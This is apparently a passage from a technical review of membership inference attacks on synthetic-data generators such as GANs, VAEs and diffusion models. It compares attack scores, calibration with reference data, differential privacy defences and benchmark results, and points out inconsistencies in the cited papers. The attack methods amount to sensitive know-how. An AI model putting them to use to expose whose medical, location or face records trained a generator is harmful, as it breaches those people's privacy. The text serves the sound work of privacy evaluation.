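- **CelebA**, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. They used at most 20,000, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.
- **MIMIC-III**, the intensive-care records described earlier.
- **Instagram check-ins in New York** from 2013 to 2017, for 34,336 users with at least 100 check-ins each. A record gives a user's longitude and latitude at 2,024 points in time, or 4,048 numbers. Where a user had not checked in, Chen and colleagues interpolated the position.

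The main targets for face images were PGGAN, WGAN-GP, DCGAN and VAEGAN, which combines a GAN with a VAE. The targets for patient records were WGAN-GP and MedGAN, a GAN designed for medical records. The only target for location traces was WGAN-GP.

Without calibration, the attack on PGGAN had an AUC of 1.00 when the generator had trained on 64 faces. The AUC was 0.95 at 1,024 faces, but fell to 0.79 at 2,048, 0.58 at 4,096 and 0.51 at 20,000. Besides reduced overfitting, the attacker's fixed set of 20,000 synthetic faces may have contributed to the decline, because it provides 313 faces per member when there are 64 members, but only one when there are 20,000. This is probably a minor factor, since the white-box attack searches the generator directly, without this limit, and its AUC fell similarly, from 1.00 to 0.55.

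In Chen and colleagues' black-box experiments, the raw attack on MedGAN had an AUC of only 0.54 at 512 patients, and calibration raised it to 0.58. These results do not support a threshold as general as the one in their warning that membership privacy is "highly likely to be compromised" with fewer than 10,000 training records.

The experiments also suggest that poor generators are harder to attack, because their output represents many training records badly. DCGAN and VAEGAN produced the least realistic faces, and the full black-box attack was close to guessing against both. With white-box access, however, VAEGAN was the most vulnerable of the four generators, so a model that produces poor images can still have memorised training data that a black-box attack fails to detect.

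The choice of non-members also affected the face results. In one design, Chen and colleagues picked the training images at random, so non-members could include other photographs of the same people. In the other, they trained on every image of the selected people, so all the non-members were photographs of people absent from the training data. The second design raised the raw AUC against PGGAN from 0.51 to 0.53. It is a fair test of whether a person's photographs were in the data, but this is easier to determine than whether a particular photograph was.

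### How much calibration helped

The next table gives the AUC of the full black-box attack before and after calibration with a reference generator.

| Training records | MIMIC-III, WGAN-GP | MIMIC-III, MedGAN | Instagram, WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.78 → 0.91 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.57 → 0.63 | 0.97 → 0.98 |
| 512 | 0.87 → 0.94 | 0.54 → 0.58 | 0.90 → 0.91 |
| 1,024 | 0.81 → 0.89 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.72 → 0.80 |
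| 2,048 | 0.68 → 0.84 | 0.52 → 0.53 | 0.54 → 0.72 |
| 4,096 | 0.54 → 0.67 | 0.51 → 0.52 | 0.50 → 0.65 |
| 8,192 | 0.52 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.50 → 0.57 |

Against WGAN-GP, calibration helped most at 2,048 and 4,096 records. With fewer records, the uncalibrated attack left little room for improvement, and with more, there was less overfitting to detect. Against MedGAN, by contrast, the largest gain came at 64 records, and the gains shrank as the number of records grew.

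The Instagram result at 4,096 users is the study's best evidence for calibration. The raw distance did no better than guessing, but the calibrated score reached 0.65. A company that checked only raw distances before publishing would have wrongly concluded that its synthetic data revealed nothing about membership.

The gains on faces were much smaller in the full black-box setting. All these results come from generators trained on 20,000 CelebA images. The uncalibrated figures match those for the easier design, in which the non-members are people who do not appear in the training images.

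| Access | PGGAN | WGAN-GP | DCGAN | VAEGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full black-box | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.51 → 0.52 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Partial black-box | 0.57 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.58 → 0.59 |
| White-box | 0.59 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.64 | 0.55 → 0.55 | 0.63 → 0.76 |

In both black-box settings, the reference generator was trained on a different face dataset, so it may not have reliably indicated which CelebA images are hard to reproduce. With white-box access, the reference generator shared the target's architecture, and the gains were larger for three of the four GANs. But the white-box attacker also searches for the closest possible output instead of relying on random ones, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from a better reference.

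Calibration raised the AUC in 52 of the 62 comparisons in Chen and colleagues' tables, left it unchanged in eight and lowered it in two, although they write that it helped "in all cases". Four of the eight ties were already at 1.00 and could not improve. Both declines were in white-box attacks on MedGAN, from 0.99 to 0.96 at 64 patients and from 0.88 to 0.87 at 128, where the raw distance already separated members from non-members well.

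Other figures are inconsistent. The gain for the white-box attack on VAEGAN is 0.2 in the text but 0.13 in the table. The calibrated white-box AUC against WGAN-GP on faces is 0.64 in one table and 0.66 in another.

The tables also lack error bars, which matters for the smallest gains. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.013. Comparing two scores on the same records reduces this error, but not the variation from retraining the generators. The gains of 0.01 on faces are therefore weak evidence, while the gains of 0.15 or more on patient records and location traces are unlikely to be due to chance.

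### Comparison with LOGAN and the Monte Carlo attack

Chen and colleagues report that their full black-box attack consistently beat the Monte Carlo attack, beat LOGAN on patients and locations, and was comparable to LOGAN on faces. However, they calibrated only their own score, so the table below also includes their uncalibrated score. They did not run the Monte Carlo attack on patients or locations because its image distances do not apply to those data.

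| Attack | CelebA, PGGAN, 20,000 | MIMIC-III, WGAN-GP, 1,024 | MIMIC-III, WGAN-GP, 2,048 | MIMIC-III, MedGAN, 64 | Instagram, WGAN-GP, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.52 | – | – | – | – |
| LOGAN, synthetic records only | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Nearest-synthetic distance | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Calibrated distance | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
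| LOGAN, target's discriminator | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without calibration, the distance did clearly worse than LOGAN against WGAN-GP on patient records. Even the calibrated distance did worse than LOGAN at 1,024 patients, contrary to the general claim. Against MedGAN at 64 patients, the distance did far better than LOGAN. This contrast is probably partly due to architecture, because Chen and colleagues used WGAN-GP as LOGAN's attack model for patients and locations, which gave the attacker's GAN the same design as the target when the target was WGAN-GP.

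An attacker could also calibrate LOGAN, for instance by subtracting the score of a discriminator trained on a reference generator's output. Chen and colleagues did not test this, so their results show the value of calibration more clearly than the value of distance as the underlying score. Distance does have the practical advantage of needing no training.

On faces, the uncalibrated distance beat the Monte Carlo attack by only 0.01 in AUC. Chen and colleagues also gave the Monte Carlo attack 20,000 synthetic images, whereas Hilprecht and colleagues had used a million. But increasing the number from 20,000 to 100,000 raised its AUC by only 0.01, as it did for LOGAN and the calibrated distance.

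For WGAN-GP trained on 8,192 patients, an attacker with the discriminator reached an AUC of 0.98, while the calibrated distance attack on the synthetic records reached 0.56. A low score for the distance attack is evidence about the published records, but weak evidence about whether the whole model is safe to publish.

### Differential privacy with a vacuous guarantee

Chen and colleagues also tested a defence by training PGGAN on faces with differentially private stochastic gradient descent. At each training step, this method limits how much each record can change the model's parameters, then adds random noise. They set the noise scale at 0.0001, the highest value that still gave good-looking faces. At that setting, the standard deviation of the noise was one ten-thousandth of the most a single image could contribute.

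With so little noise, ε was above 10¹⁰ at δ = 10⁻⁵, a guarantee too weak to rule out any attack. Even so, the attacks became less effective:

| Attack on PGGAN | Training images | AUC without the defence | AUC with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full black-box, calibrated | 20,000 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Partial black-box, calibrated | 20,000 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| White-box, calibrated | 20,000 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Full black-box | 2,048 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
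| Full black-box | 1,024 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Full black-box | 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Differentially private training reduced the attack's success in some settings, but without a meaningful privacy guarantee. Chen and colleagues describe it more loosely as effective against their attack. It did not protect the smallest training sets, whose members were already the most exposed. It also made training ten times slower and the faces slightly less realistic.

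*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial explanation for such results. The formal guarantee must hold against an attacker who knows every record but one, and at ε = 7 such an attacker could be right 99.9% of the time. A realistic attacker knows much less about the other records. For one private mechanism and certain simulated populations, the paper found that this uncertainty made the effective ε 75 times smaller, so an ε of 7.5 protected as well as an ε of 0.1. The theory cannot account for the result on faces, because dividing an ε of 10¹⁰ by 75 still leaves more than 100 million.

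The cap on each image's influence may be a better explanation, because it limits how strongly the model can learn from an unusual face, but Chen and colleagues did not test the cap without the noise. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes private training as a valid heuristic defence even without a provable guarantee, and reports that it consistently outperformed other heuristic defences in the paper's case studies. *Stolen Memories* (2019), however, reports from attacks on classifiers that private training may help only when ε is sufficiently small.

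Hayes and colleagues had tested stronger privacy guarantees with a different method that adds noise inside the discriminator. The white-box attack did no better than guessing at ε = 1.5, but was 85% accurate at ε = 28.3. The generated faces were very poor below ε = 10. The two studies suggest that it was hard to get both usable faces and a meaningful privacy guarantee from these early GANs.

The type of generator also affects how much protection a given ε provides. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) found that diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, leak more about membership than GANs with the same ε.

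### Later tests on diffusion models

Matsumoto, Miura and Yanai (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, repeated the full black-box GAN-Leaks attack on CelebA and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained a DCGAN and a diffusion model on 12,000 images each and gave the attacker 12,000 synthetic images. The AUC was between 0.495 and 0.503 in all four tests. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack found between 1.05% and 1.19% of members, where guessing would find 1%. The AUCs agree with Chen and colleagues' raw AUC of 0.51 at 20,000 faces. Matsumoto and colleagues also attacked the DCGANs through their discriminators and reached AUCs of 0.70 on CelebA and 0.78 on CIFAR-10, so these GANs had overfitted.

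*Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023) reached a similar result with a diffusion model trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. Among the black-box attacks, the Monte Carlo attack and GAN-Leaks were largely ineffective, and LOGAN worked only marginally. The paper notes that the original experiments trained models on at most about 10% of their data, which encourages overfitting. The synthetic images were also almost as similar to unseen images as to the members. On a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images, they scored 9.66 against the members and 9.85 against the unseen images.

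The diffusion model still retained information about its members. A new attack in the same paper, which measures the model's errors as it removes noise from the query image, reached an AUC of 0.88 on CIFAR-10. That attack needs access to the model's intermediate steps, which a publisher of synthetic images does not release.

The paper also tested the white-box version of GAN-Leaks. Searching for the best latent code would have taken too much computation, so the researchers supplied the codes themselves and described the results as an upper limit on the attack's performance. The AUC was 0.65 on CIFAR-10 but 0.46 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more categories. An AUC below 0.5 means that the attack tended to give non-members higher membership scores than members. The 0.46 cannot be a true upper limit, because reversing the scores would give 0.54.

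Li, Chen and Fan (2025), in *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection*, use GAN-Leaks as a baseline. Their AUCs for it match the earlier paper's to three decimal places on all three datasets that the two papers share, and the true positive rates match exactly. Separately trained models would almost never agree so closely, so Li and colleagues probably took the figures from the earlier paper. If so, their results are not a second test of GAN-Leaks.

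## Controlled experiments on the reference dataset

Chen and colleagues showed that calibration can strengthen an attack, but they did not test how much the improvement depends on the reference data. Van Breugel and colleagues varied the amount and quality of reference data. Their results suggest that even poor reference data can help, although the method of calibration matters.

### The main experiment

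The main dataset was California Housing, which has 20,640 records and eight numerical columns. Van Breugel and colleagues trained TVAE, a variational autoencoder designed for tables, on 500 records for 2,000 epochs, or passes through the data, and drew 10,000 synthetic records from it. The attacker also had 10,000 reference records. Half of the query records were members. Each result is an average over eight runs.

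They then varied the number of training records and the number of epochs. The attacks' AUC rose with fewer records or more epochs, since both encourage overfitting. With many training records, the AUC of every attack fell to nearly 0.5.

DOMIAS, which divides the estimated synthetic density by the estimated real density, consistently beat five earlier attacks. Three of those had no reference data, which gave DOMIAS an advantage. The fairer comparisons are with calibrated GAN-Leaks and with LOGAN's classifier, which learns to separate synthetic from reference records. Both had the same reference set as DOMIAS and still did worse.

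Besides using an overfitted generator, the experiment favours the attacker by providing 20 synthetic records for every training record, whereas a publisher might release only one. It also uses synthetic and reference sets of equal size, which avoids the bias that unequal sets cause when an attacker subtracts distances.

### Separating the reference data from the density estimator

Unlike earlier attacks, DOMIAS uses both a density ratio and a normalizing flow, so either could explain its success. To separate their effects, van Breugel and colleagues scored the query records with all four combinations of score (the synthetic density alone or the density ratio) and density estimator (a flow or Gaussian kernels).

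The density ratio accounted for most of the improvement. The flow added a smaller gain only when there was enough data. The choice of estimator mattered most for the density of the real data, which is the denominator of the ratio. Even so, a rough estimate from a small reference set was better than using no reference data.

Standard theory helps explain why a small reference set can be useful. For a smooth density in d dimensions, the typical error of a well-tuned kernel estimate shrinks as n^(−2/(d+4)), where n is the number of records. Ten times as many reference records therefore reduce the error by only about a third with eight columns, and by about 11% with 35. An attacker may gain more from getting a small reference set in the first place than from enlarging it.

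A larger synthetic set improved all four attacks. Van Breugel and colleagues attribute this to a better estimate of the synthetic density and advise publishers to consider how much data they release.

They repeated these experiments on a private dataset of 40,300 heart-failure patients, with 25 yes-or-no columns and ten numerical ones. The results were noisier but showed the same trends.

### Comparing generators

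van Breugel and colleagues also used DOMIAS to compare eight types of generator on California Housing. They measured the quality of the synthetic data by its statistical distance from unseen real records. As a baseline, they sampled training records and added random noise to them.

Higher-quality synthetic data was generally more vulnerable. The best compromises were TVAE, a normalizing flow, PrivBayes (a differentially private method) and, surprisingly, the noise baseline. Three of the GANs did worse than adding noise. Another GAN, ADS-GAN, has a setting that pushes synthetic records away from training records. Increasing it reduced vulnerability and at first improved quality, probably by reducing overfitting, but a high setting distorted the data.

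They found no evidence that variational autoencoders are more vulnerable than GANs, unlike Hilprecht and colleagues. Hilprecht and colleagues' finding came from image data and from attacks that used no reference data, so it may not apply to tabular data.

### A shifted reference population

To test the effect of imperfectly matched reference data, van Breugel and colleagues imagined a healthcare provider that publishes synthetic records of patients with diabetes. The attacker's reference set also includes patients without diabetes, but has no column to tell them apart. Using the heart-failure data, they raised the share of non-diabetics in the reference set from zero to 80%, the same share as in the full dataset.

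DOMIAS weakened as the share rose. Its performance dropped very little for small shifts, and it still beat the density-only attack for small to moderate ones.

The density ratio shows why the size of the shift matters. Let w be the share of non-diabetics in the reference set, and let r(x) be the density of non-diabetics at x divided by the density of diabetics there. If the attacker estimates both densities perfectly, the score is

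(correct density ratio) × 1 / ((1 − w) + w·r(x))

The second factor is the error from using the wrong population.

| Type of record | w = 20% | w = 50% | w = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found only among diabetics (r = 0) | 1.25 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Equally common in both groups (r = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four times as common among non-diabetics (r = 4) | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The factor can change the ranking because it differs between records. At w = 20%, it is twice as large for the first type of record as for the last, and at w = 80% it is 17 times as large. The score then depends heavily on how typical of diabetes a patient's record is, whether or not the provider used that record.

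The test is weakened by drawing query records from the shifted population. All the members had diabetes, so any query record from a patient without diabetes was a non-member. An attack could reject such records because they did not look diabetic, without detecting any overfitting. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) demonstrates this problem in a simulation with 2,000 members and 2,000 non-members, where attacks looked more successful when the non-members came from a shifted distribution. The results for large shifts may therefore overstate how well DOMIAS can tell which patients with diabetes were in the training data. The density-only attack benefits from the same flaw, so the effect on the comparison between the two attacks is unclear.

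### A mean and a standard deviation instead of data

An attacker with no reference records may still know some published statistics. van Breugel and colleagues gave the attacker only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of median income in California Housing. They modelled income as a normal distribution and treated the other seven columns as uniform. The score becomes

log score = log p̂_G(x) + (x₁ − μ)²/(2σ²) + constant

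where p̂_G is the estimated synthetic density and x₁ is the record's median income. Compared with a record at the mean, the second term multiplies the score by 1.6 at one standard deviation and by 90 at three. The attacker thus allows for the fact that records with extreme incomes are rare in reality.

Even this crude correction beat the attacks that used the synthetic density alone. An outsider could easily obtain such statistics, so the result is good evidence that a publisher cannot rule out calibration just because no similar dataset is available. But it comes from one column of one dataset, and a normal distribution can be a poor model of income. If real incomes have a longer upper tail, the attacker will wrongly treat many high-income records as signs of overfitting, since the correction multiplies the score by about 270,000 at five standard deviations above the mean.

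### Faces in 128 dimensions

van Breugel and colleagues also tested DOMIAS on CelebA, the celebrity face dataset. They trained a variational autoencoder on 1,000 faces, generated 10,000 and gave the attacker 10,000 real reference faces. Estimating densities for full images would have been expensive, so they used another autoencoder to reduce each image to 128 numbers and fitted the flow to those.

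DOMIAS had the highest AUC, while most of the other attacks did little better than guessing. Among the 2% of faces that DOMIAS ranked highest, 65.7% were members, compared with 54.8% for the next-best attack. If the ranking covered all 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the top 2% contained 40 faces, about 26 of them members. The standard deviation across runs was 11.6 percentage points, so an attacker could do much better or worse on a single release.

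They do not say which images they used to train the second autoencoder. If these included the members, the 128 numbers might have contained information about membership that an outsider would not have.

The success in 128 dimensions contrasts with Ward and colleagues' report that DOMIAS failed on census records with 109 columns. The type of data may matter more than the number of columns. The autoencoder produces continuous numbers, whereas encoded census tables consist largely of zeros and ones, which smooth density estimates fit badly.

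### The higher risk of a minority group

In the heart-failure data, patients taking angiotensin II receptor blockers, a type of blood-pressure drug, form a small cluster separate from most other patients. DOMIAS was significantly more accurate on this group than on patients overall. Calibrated GAN-Leaks also showed the higher risk. The other earlier attacks did not, and most of them made the group look safer than average.

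van Breugel and colleagues attribute the higher risk to generators overfitting where training records are sparse. Ward and colleagues likewise state in their paper on Gen-LRA that generators typically memorise rare records more strongly. The density-only version of DOMIAS missed most of the group's extra risk, so the reference data were essential for finding it.

The way van Breugel and colleagues measured accuracy may exaggerate the difference between attacks. If they used their suggested threshold, the median score of all query records, an attack that scores the whole group below the median will label everyone in it a non-member. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack's accuracy in the group is 50%, even if it ranks members above non-members. An attacker who set a separate threshold for these patients might do better without any reference data.

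Rare records do not always belong to disadvantaged people. Ward and colleagues applied their Data Plagiarism Index to synthetic census data from Tab-DDPM, a diffusion model for tables. Most of the 1% of training records with the highest index belonged to married, white, middle-aged people with high capital gains and incomes above $50,000. Because the index mainly measures over-representation, their high scores are weak evidence that the generator exposed individual members. Across the whole dataset, the index had an AUC of only 0.51 as an attack on Tab-DDPM.

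### Why calibration reduced precision

Calibrated GAN-Leaks detected the minority group's higher risk. But when van Breugel and colleagues looked at the top-scored 20% of heart-failure records, its precision was only 57.0%, compared with 74.9% for raw GAN-Leaks and 86.2% for DOMIAS.

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the precision over eight runs. The last three columns are calculated from the precision. The final column assumes that the attacker keeps the same threshold but only one candidate in ten is a member.

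| Attack | Reference data | Precision in top 20% | TPR | FPR | Precision if 10% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOMIAS | Yes | 86.2% ± 5.5 | 34% | 6% | 41% |
| GAN-Leaks, raw | No | 74.9% ± 3.1 | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Monte Carlo | No | 74.2% ± 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 24% |
| LOGAN, classifier | Yes | 72.6% ± 5.3 | 29% | 11% | 23% |
| GAN-Leaks, calibrated | Yes | 57.0% ± 4.1 | 23% | 17% | 13% |
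| LOGAN, GAN trained on synthetic data | No | 51.0% ± 3.9 | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The 18-percentage-point gap between raw and calibrated GAN-Leaks is too large to be chance variation between runs. The problem is probably the subtraction of distances. Reference data alone cannot explain the gap, because DOMIAS and the LOGAN classifier used the same data and did much better.

The likely explanation is that the difference between two distances varies most for isolated records, though this is an inference and not a finding of the study. Suppose the synthetic and reference sets are the same size, the generator has copied nobody, and the data have eight effective dimensions. The distance to the nearest record in each set then has a standard deviation of about 15% of its average. The difference between the two distances averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 21% of the average distance,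 which is largest for isolated records.

That is a standard deviation of 0.04 for a common record with an average distance of 0.2, and 0.53 for an isolated record with an average distance of 2.5. About 22% of isolated non-members would have a calibrated score above 0.4 by chance. Common non-members would almost never score that high, and common members normally could not, because the score cannot exceed the reference distance. Isolated non-members would therefore fill much of the top of the ranking. The raw score avoids this error because it ranks isolated records low.

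Yes-or-no columns could make the problem worse. Van Breugel and colleagues standardised the data, dividing each column by its standard deviation. If they did this for the yes-or-no columns, a mismatch in a condition that affects 5% of patients adds 21 to the squared distance, compared with 4 for a condition that affects half. A patient with a rare condition could get a high calibrated score simply because the nearest synthetic patient had the condition and the nearest reference patient did not.

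This explanation is compatible with the minority-group result. Calibration stops the attack from treating isolated patients as non-members by default, which can improve accuracy within the group. But it also lets isolated non-members from anywhere in the dataset reach the top 20%. Van Breugel and colleagues do not report which non-members were in the top 20%, so the explanation remains untested. Dividing the two distances instead of subtracting them would be a simple test, since random variation in the ratio does not grow with the average distance.

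Research on classifiers provides indirect support. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) corrects a classifier's score for how difficult the record is, and reports AUC gains of up to 0.10. He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?*, found that the same correction can raise the scores of difficult non-members. They explain this by treating the target and reference models' scores as independent, so subtracting one from the other adds their variances. On an image classifier, calibration raised the scores of about half of the non-members with large errors.

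But calibration affected the top of the ranking differently in those experiments. On four image datasets, He and colleagues found that it raised the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from at most 0.1% to between 1.2% and 2.0%, while lowering the AUC on three of the four. The difference may come from the raw scores. A classifier can have almost no error on many easy non-members, so these take up many of the top places in the raw ranking. In the heart-failure data, the smallest raw distances already identified members fairly well, so calibration could more easily make the top of the ranking worse.

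He et al. propose training a small model to combine the raw and calibrated scores, so that it can reject records whose high calibrated score conflicts with the raw score. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) also recommends using both scores. This could also help against synthetic data, but an attacker would need examples of members and non-members to train the model, which they could get by training their own generator on part of the reference set. However, rejecting records far from the synthetic data would also remove some of the rare members that calibration is meant to find.

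### Attacks with little reference data, or none

A publisher testing its own generator may have to set aside most of its data as reference records. Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026) point out in *ReMIA* that the main DOMIAS design needs 500 training records, 500 non-members and 10,000 reference records, in total 22 times as many records as the generator trains on. A hospital with 11,000 patients that copied this design would test a generator trained on only 500 of them. That generator would probably overfit much more than one trained on all 11,000, so the test would overstate the risk of the actual release.

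Their alternative splits the publisher's records into two training sets, which may overlap, and trains a generator on each. A classifier learns to distinguish the two synthetic sets, then guesses which training set each unshared real record came from. With 10,000 records, each generator could train on 6,000 shared records and 2,000 of its own. In effect, each synthetic set serves as the reference data for the other. This should also cancel faults common to both generators, much as the reference generator does in the original GAN-Leaks attack. Scassola and colleagues report sensitivity comparable to that of the strongest membership attacks, but their task is easier than an outsider's, because an outsider does not have a second synthetic set from the same kind of generator.

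An attacker with no real reference data can use the synthetic data instead, but not in a density ratio, because using the same synthetic set in the numerator and denominator would give every record a ratio of 1. In *Synthetic is all you need*, Guépin, Meeus and colleagues (2023) use shadow models, which are generators that the attacker trains with and without the query record to learn what difference it makes. They tested this on ten especially vulnerable records, using two census datasets and two types of generator.

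| Attacker's data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real reference data | 77.1% |
| Unlimited synthetic data from the generator | 65.5% |
| The published synthetic set only | 62.8% |

Real reference data gave the attack a clear advantage, but even without them it did better than guessing. These figures do not apply to typical records, and the attacker must know how the publisher built the generator.

Guépin and colleagues suggest that the synthetic data work less well partly because they may already contain traces of the query record, which makes it harder to create shadow training data that exclude it. When they instead used synthetic data from a generator trained without the query record, accuracy rose to 85.8%, higher than with real reference data, but an outsider could not obtain such synthetic data.

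More recent work has tested attacks that use poor-quality data against generators of larger tables. In *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models*, Zamanlooy, Bassak and colleagues (2026) attacked generators of bank transactions and hospital records. For the bank data, they gave the attacker records from different accounts or a later period. For both datasets, they also tried two changes to the attacker's data: replacing half of the columns with random values, and drawing every column independently, which destroys the relationships between columns. They conclude that attacks can succeed even when the attacker's data follow a different distribution.

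That finding is encouraging for attackers, but it does not show that a density ratio would still work after the same changes. The attackers used their data to train shadow models, which need to reveal how a generator treats its training records, not how common each record is in the real population. Shadow models trained on a reference set with independently drawn columns could still reveal that treatment, but density estimates from the same set would be badly wrong for any record whose columns are strongly related.

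## Benchmarks and contests across many generators

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who tested their own attacks. Benchmarks run many attacks on the same synthetic sets, which makes the comparison fairer. On typical tabular datasets, most attacks do only slightly better than guessing, and calibration with reference data usually gives the nearest-synthetic distance a small advantage.

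### The Synth-MIA ranking

The *Synth-MIA* benchmark of September 2025 assumes an attacker who has a synthetic set and perhaps a reference set, but does not know which generator produced the data. Ward and colleagues took 48 tables from OpenML, a public repository, and left out tables with more than 100 columns because some generators could not handle them. They trained nine types of generator with default settings, ran each training from five random starting points, and kept the same members and non-members throughout.

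The attack is harder than in the DOMIAS experiments because the attacker has one synthetic record per member and one reference record for every eight members, instead of 20 of each per member. Ward and colleagues chose this split because a real publisher is unlikely to hold back half of its data for a privacy test.

They report individual attacks' results as ranks, not AUCs. The table gives average ranks among ten attacks, where 1 is best and random ordering would give about 5.5.

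| Attack | Reference data | Rank by AUC | Rank by TPR at zero FPR | Rank by TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Plagiarism Index | Yes | 3.60 | 6.52 | 4.38 |
| Gen-LRA | Yes | 4.00 | 3.72 | 3.81 |
| GAN-Leaks, calibrated | Yes | 4.57 | 4.20 | 4.53 |
| Classifier (random forest) | Yes | 4.92 | 6.19 | 5.42 |
| GAN-Leaks, raw | No | 4.93 | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| DOMIAS | Yes | 5.23 | 4.59 | 5.46 |
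| Monte Carlo | No | 5.96 | 5.37 | 5.82 |

Calibration improved the average rank of GAN-Leaks on every measure. The improvement is small relative to the variation in each attack's rank, which was two or three places from one synthetic set to another. The calibrated attack was the direct version, so the result does not test Chen and colleagues' reference generator.

DOMIAS had a lower AUC than the raw distance, although it had consistently beaten GAN-Leaks in van Breugel and colleagues' experiments. Ward and colleagues' much smaller reference set may explain the reversal, because errors in the estimated real density can dominate the ratio. They also used kernel estimates instead of a normalizing flow.

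The Data Plagiarism Index ranked first on AUC but last at zero FPR, probably because there were so few reference records that many query records tied at an infinite index. If even one of the tied records is a non-member, no threshold can flag the members among them without also flagging the non-member.

Every attack had the highest AUC on some of the synthetic sets, and Gen-LRA did so most often, on 25.4% of them. Ward and colleagues therefore advise publishers to run all the available attacks and report the highest result. Three of the four *Synth-MIA* authors also designed Gen-LRA and the Data Plagiarism Index, so the benchmark is an independent test of GAN-Leaks but not of those two attacks.

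### Luck in the highest score

Even the best attack on each synthetic set was usually weak. Its average AUC ranged from 0.54 for PATE-GAN, a differentially private GAN, to 0.59 for RealTabFormer, which generates each row token by token, like a language model. At an FPR of 1%, the best attack identified 4% to 7% of members. Generators that produced more realistic data tended to be more vulnerable to attack, as van Breugel and colleagues had also found.

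Ward and colleagues conclude that 2% to 5% of training records are perfectly detectable, because the best attack identified that share of members without flagging any non-member. Much of this could be chance, because some of the non-member sets are small. Sixteen of the tables have fewer than 1,100 records, and in a table of 700, only 70 serve as non-members. A random ranking would place 1.4% of members above all 70 on average, and the best of ten independent random rankings would place about 4% there. The best of ten would also have an average AUC of about 0.56.

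The effect is smaller in larger tables, and the ten attacks are not independent. But the effect could still explain most of the apparent exposure from the generators with the lowest scores. RealTabFormer's results are harder to explain this way, especially since Ward and colleagues found in other work that it often produces near-exact copies of training records.

On the ten tables where attacks worked best, the strongest attack on PATE-GAN at ε = 1 found 19% of members on average with no false accusations. If PATE-GAN had really satisfied ε = 1, an attacker could find 19% of members only by also accusing at least 7% of non-members. Even with as few as 50 non-members, the chance of accusing none of them would be only about 3%. A fault in the generator's software or in the evaluation seems more likely than so much luck on ten tables. Ward and colleagues take the result as evidence that a differentially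 private generator can fail to protect its members, though they note that the formal guarantee holds only for a correct implementation.

### Did calibration help?

The Gen-LRA paper reports scores for each of nine attacks, which Ward and colleagues ran on 1,525 synthetic sets from 35 tables and nine types of generator, using equal numbers of members and non-members. They fixed Gen-LRA at ten neighbours because a real attacker could not tune that number without knowing who the members were.

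Across all the synthetic sets, calibration improved GAN-Leaks' average rank from 4.93 to 4.11 on AUC and from 4.67 to 3.78 on TPR at zero FPR. The benefit is less clear in the 100 runs with the highest detected leakage, shown in the last three columns below.

| Attack | Share of all sets where it had the highest AUC | AUC in top runs | TPR at zero FPR in top runs | TPR at 1% FPR in top runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
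| Gen-LRA | 38.6% | 0.589 | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| GAN-Leaks, raw | 9.0% | 0.579 | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| GAN-Leaks, calibrated | 12.0% | 0.570 | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Classifier | 16.0% | 0.557 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Monte Carlo | 4.2% | 0.548 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| DOMIAS | 10.0% | 0.546 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Data Plagiarism Index | 10.7% | 0.526 | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| LOGAN | 12.7% | 0.493 | 1.3% | 1.5% |

In these runs, calibration lowered the AUC of GAN-Leaks from 0.579 to 0.570 but raised its TPR at zero FPR from 2.9% to 3.7%. Both changes are small compared with a standard deviation of about 0.04 across runs, and many runs share a table or a generator, so neither change is firm evidence that calibration helps or hurts.

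Still, AUC and TPR could plausibly move in opposite directions. RealTabFormer produced 42 of the 100 runs with the highest AUC. When a generator makes near-exact copies, the raw distance already separates copied members from everyone else, and subtracting a reference distance mostly adds noise. But at zero FPR, a single non-member who matches a synthetic record can sharply lower the TPR of the raw score. Calibration lowers that person's rank if a reference record is equally close.

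In van Breugel and colleagues' heart-failure experiment, by contrast, calibration sharply reduced precision among the highest-scored fifth of patients. The two results are compatible because that threshold allows many false accusations, whereas zero FPR allows none. They suggest that calibration's effect on the top of the ranking depends on the data and on how many people the attacker is willing to accuse.

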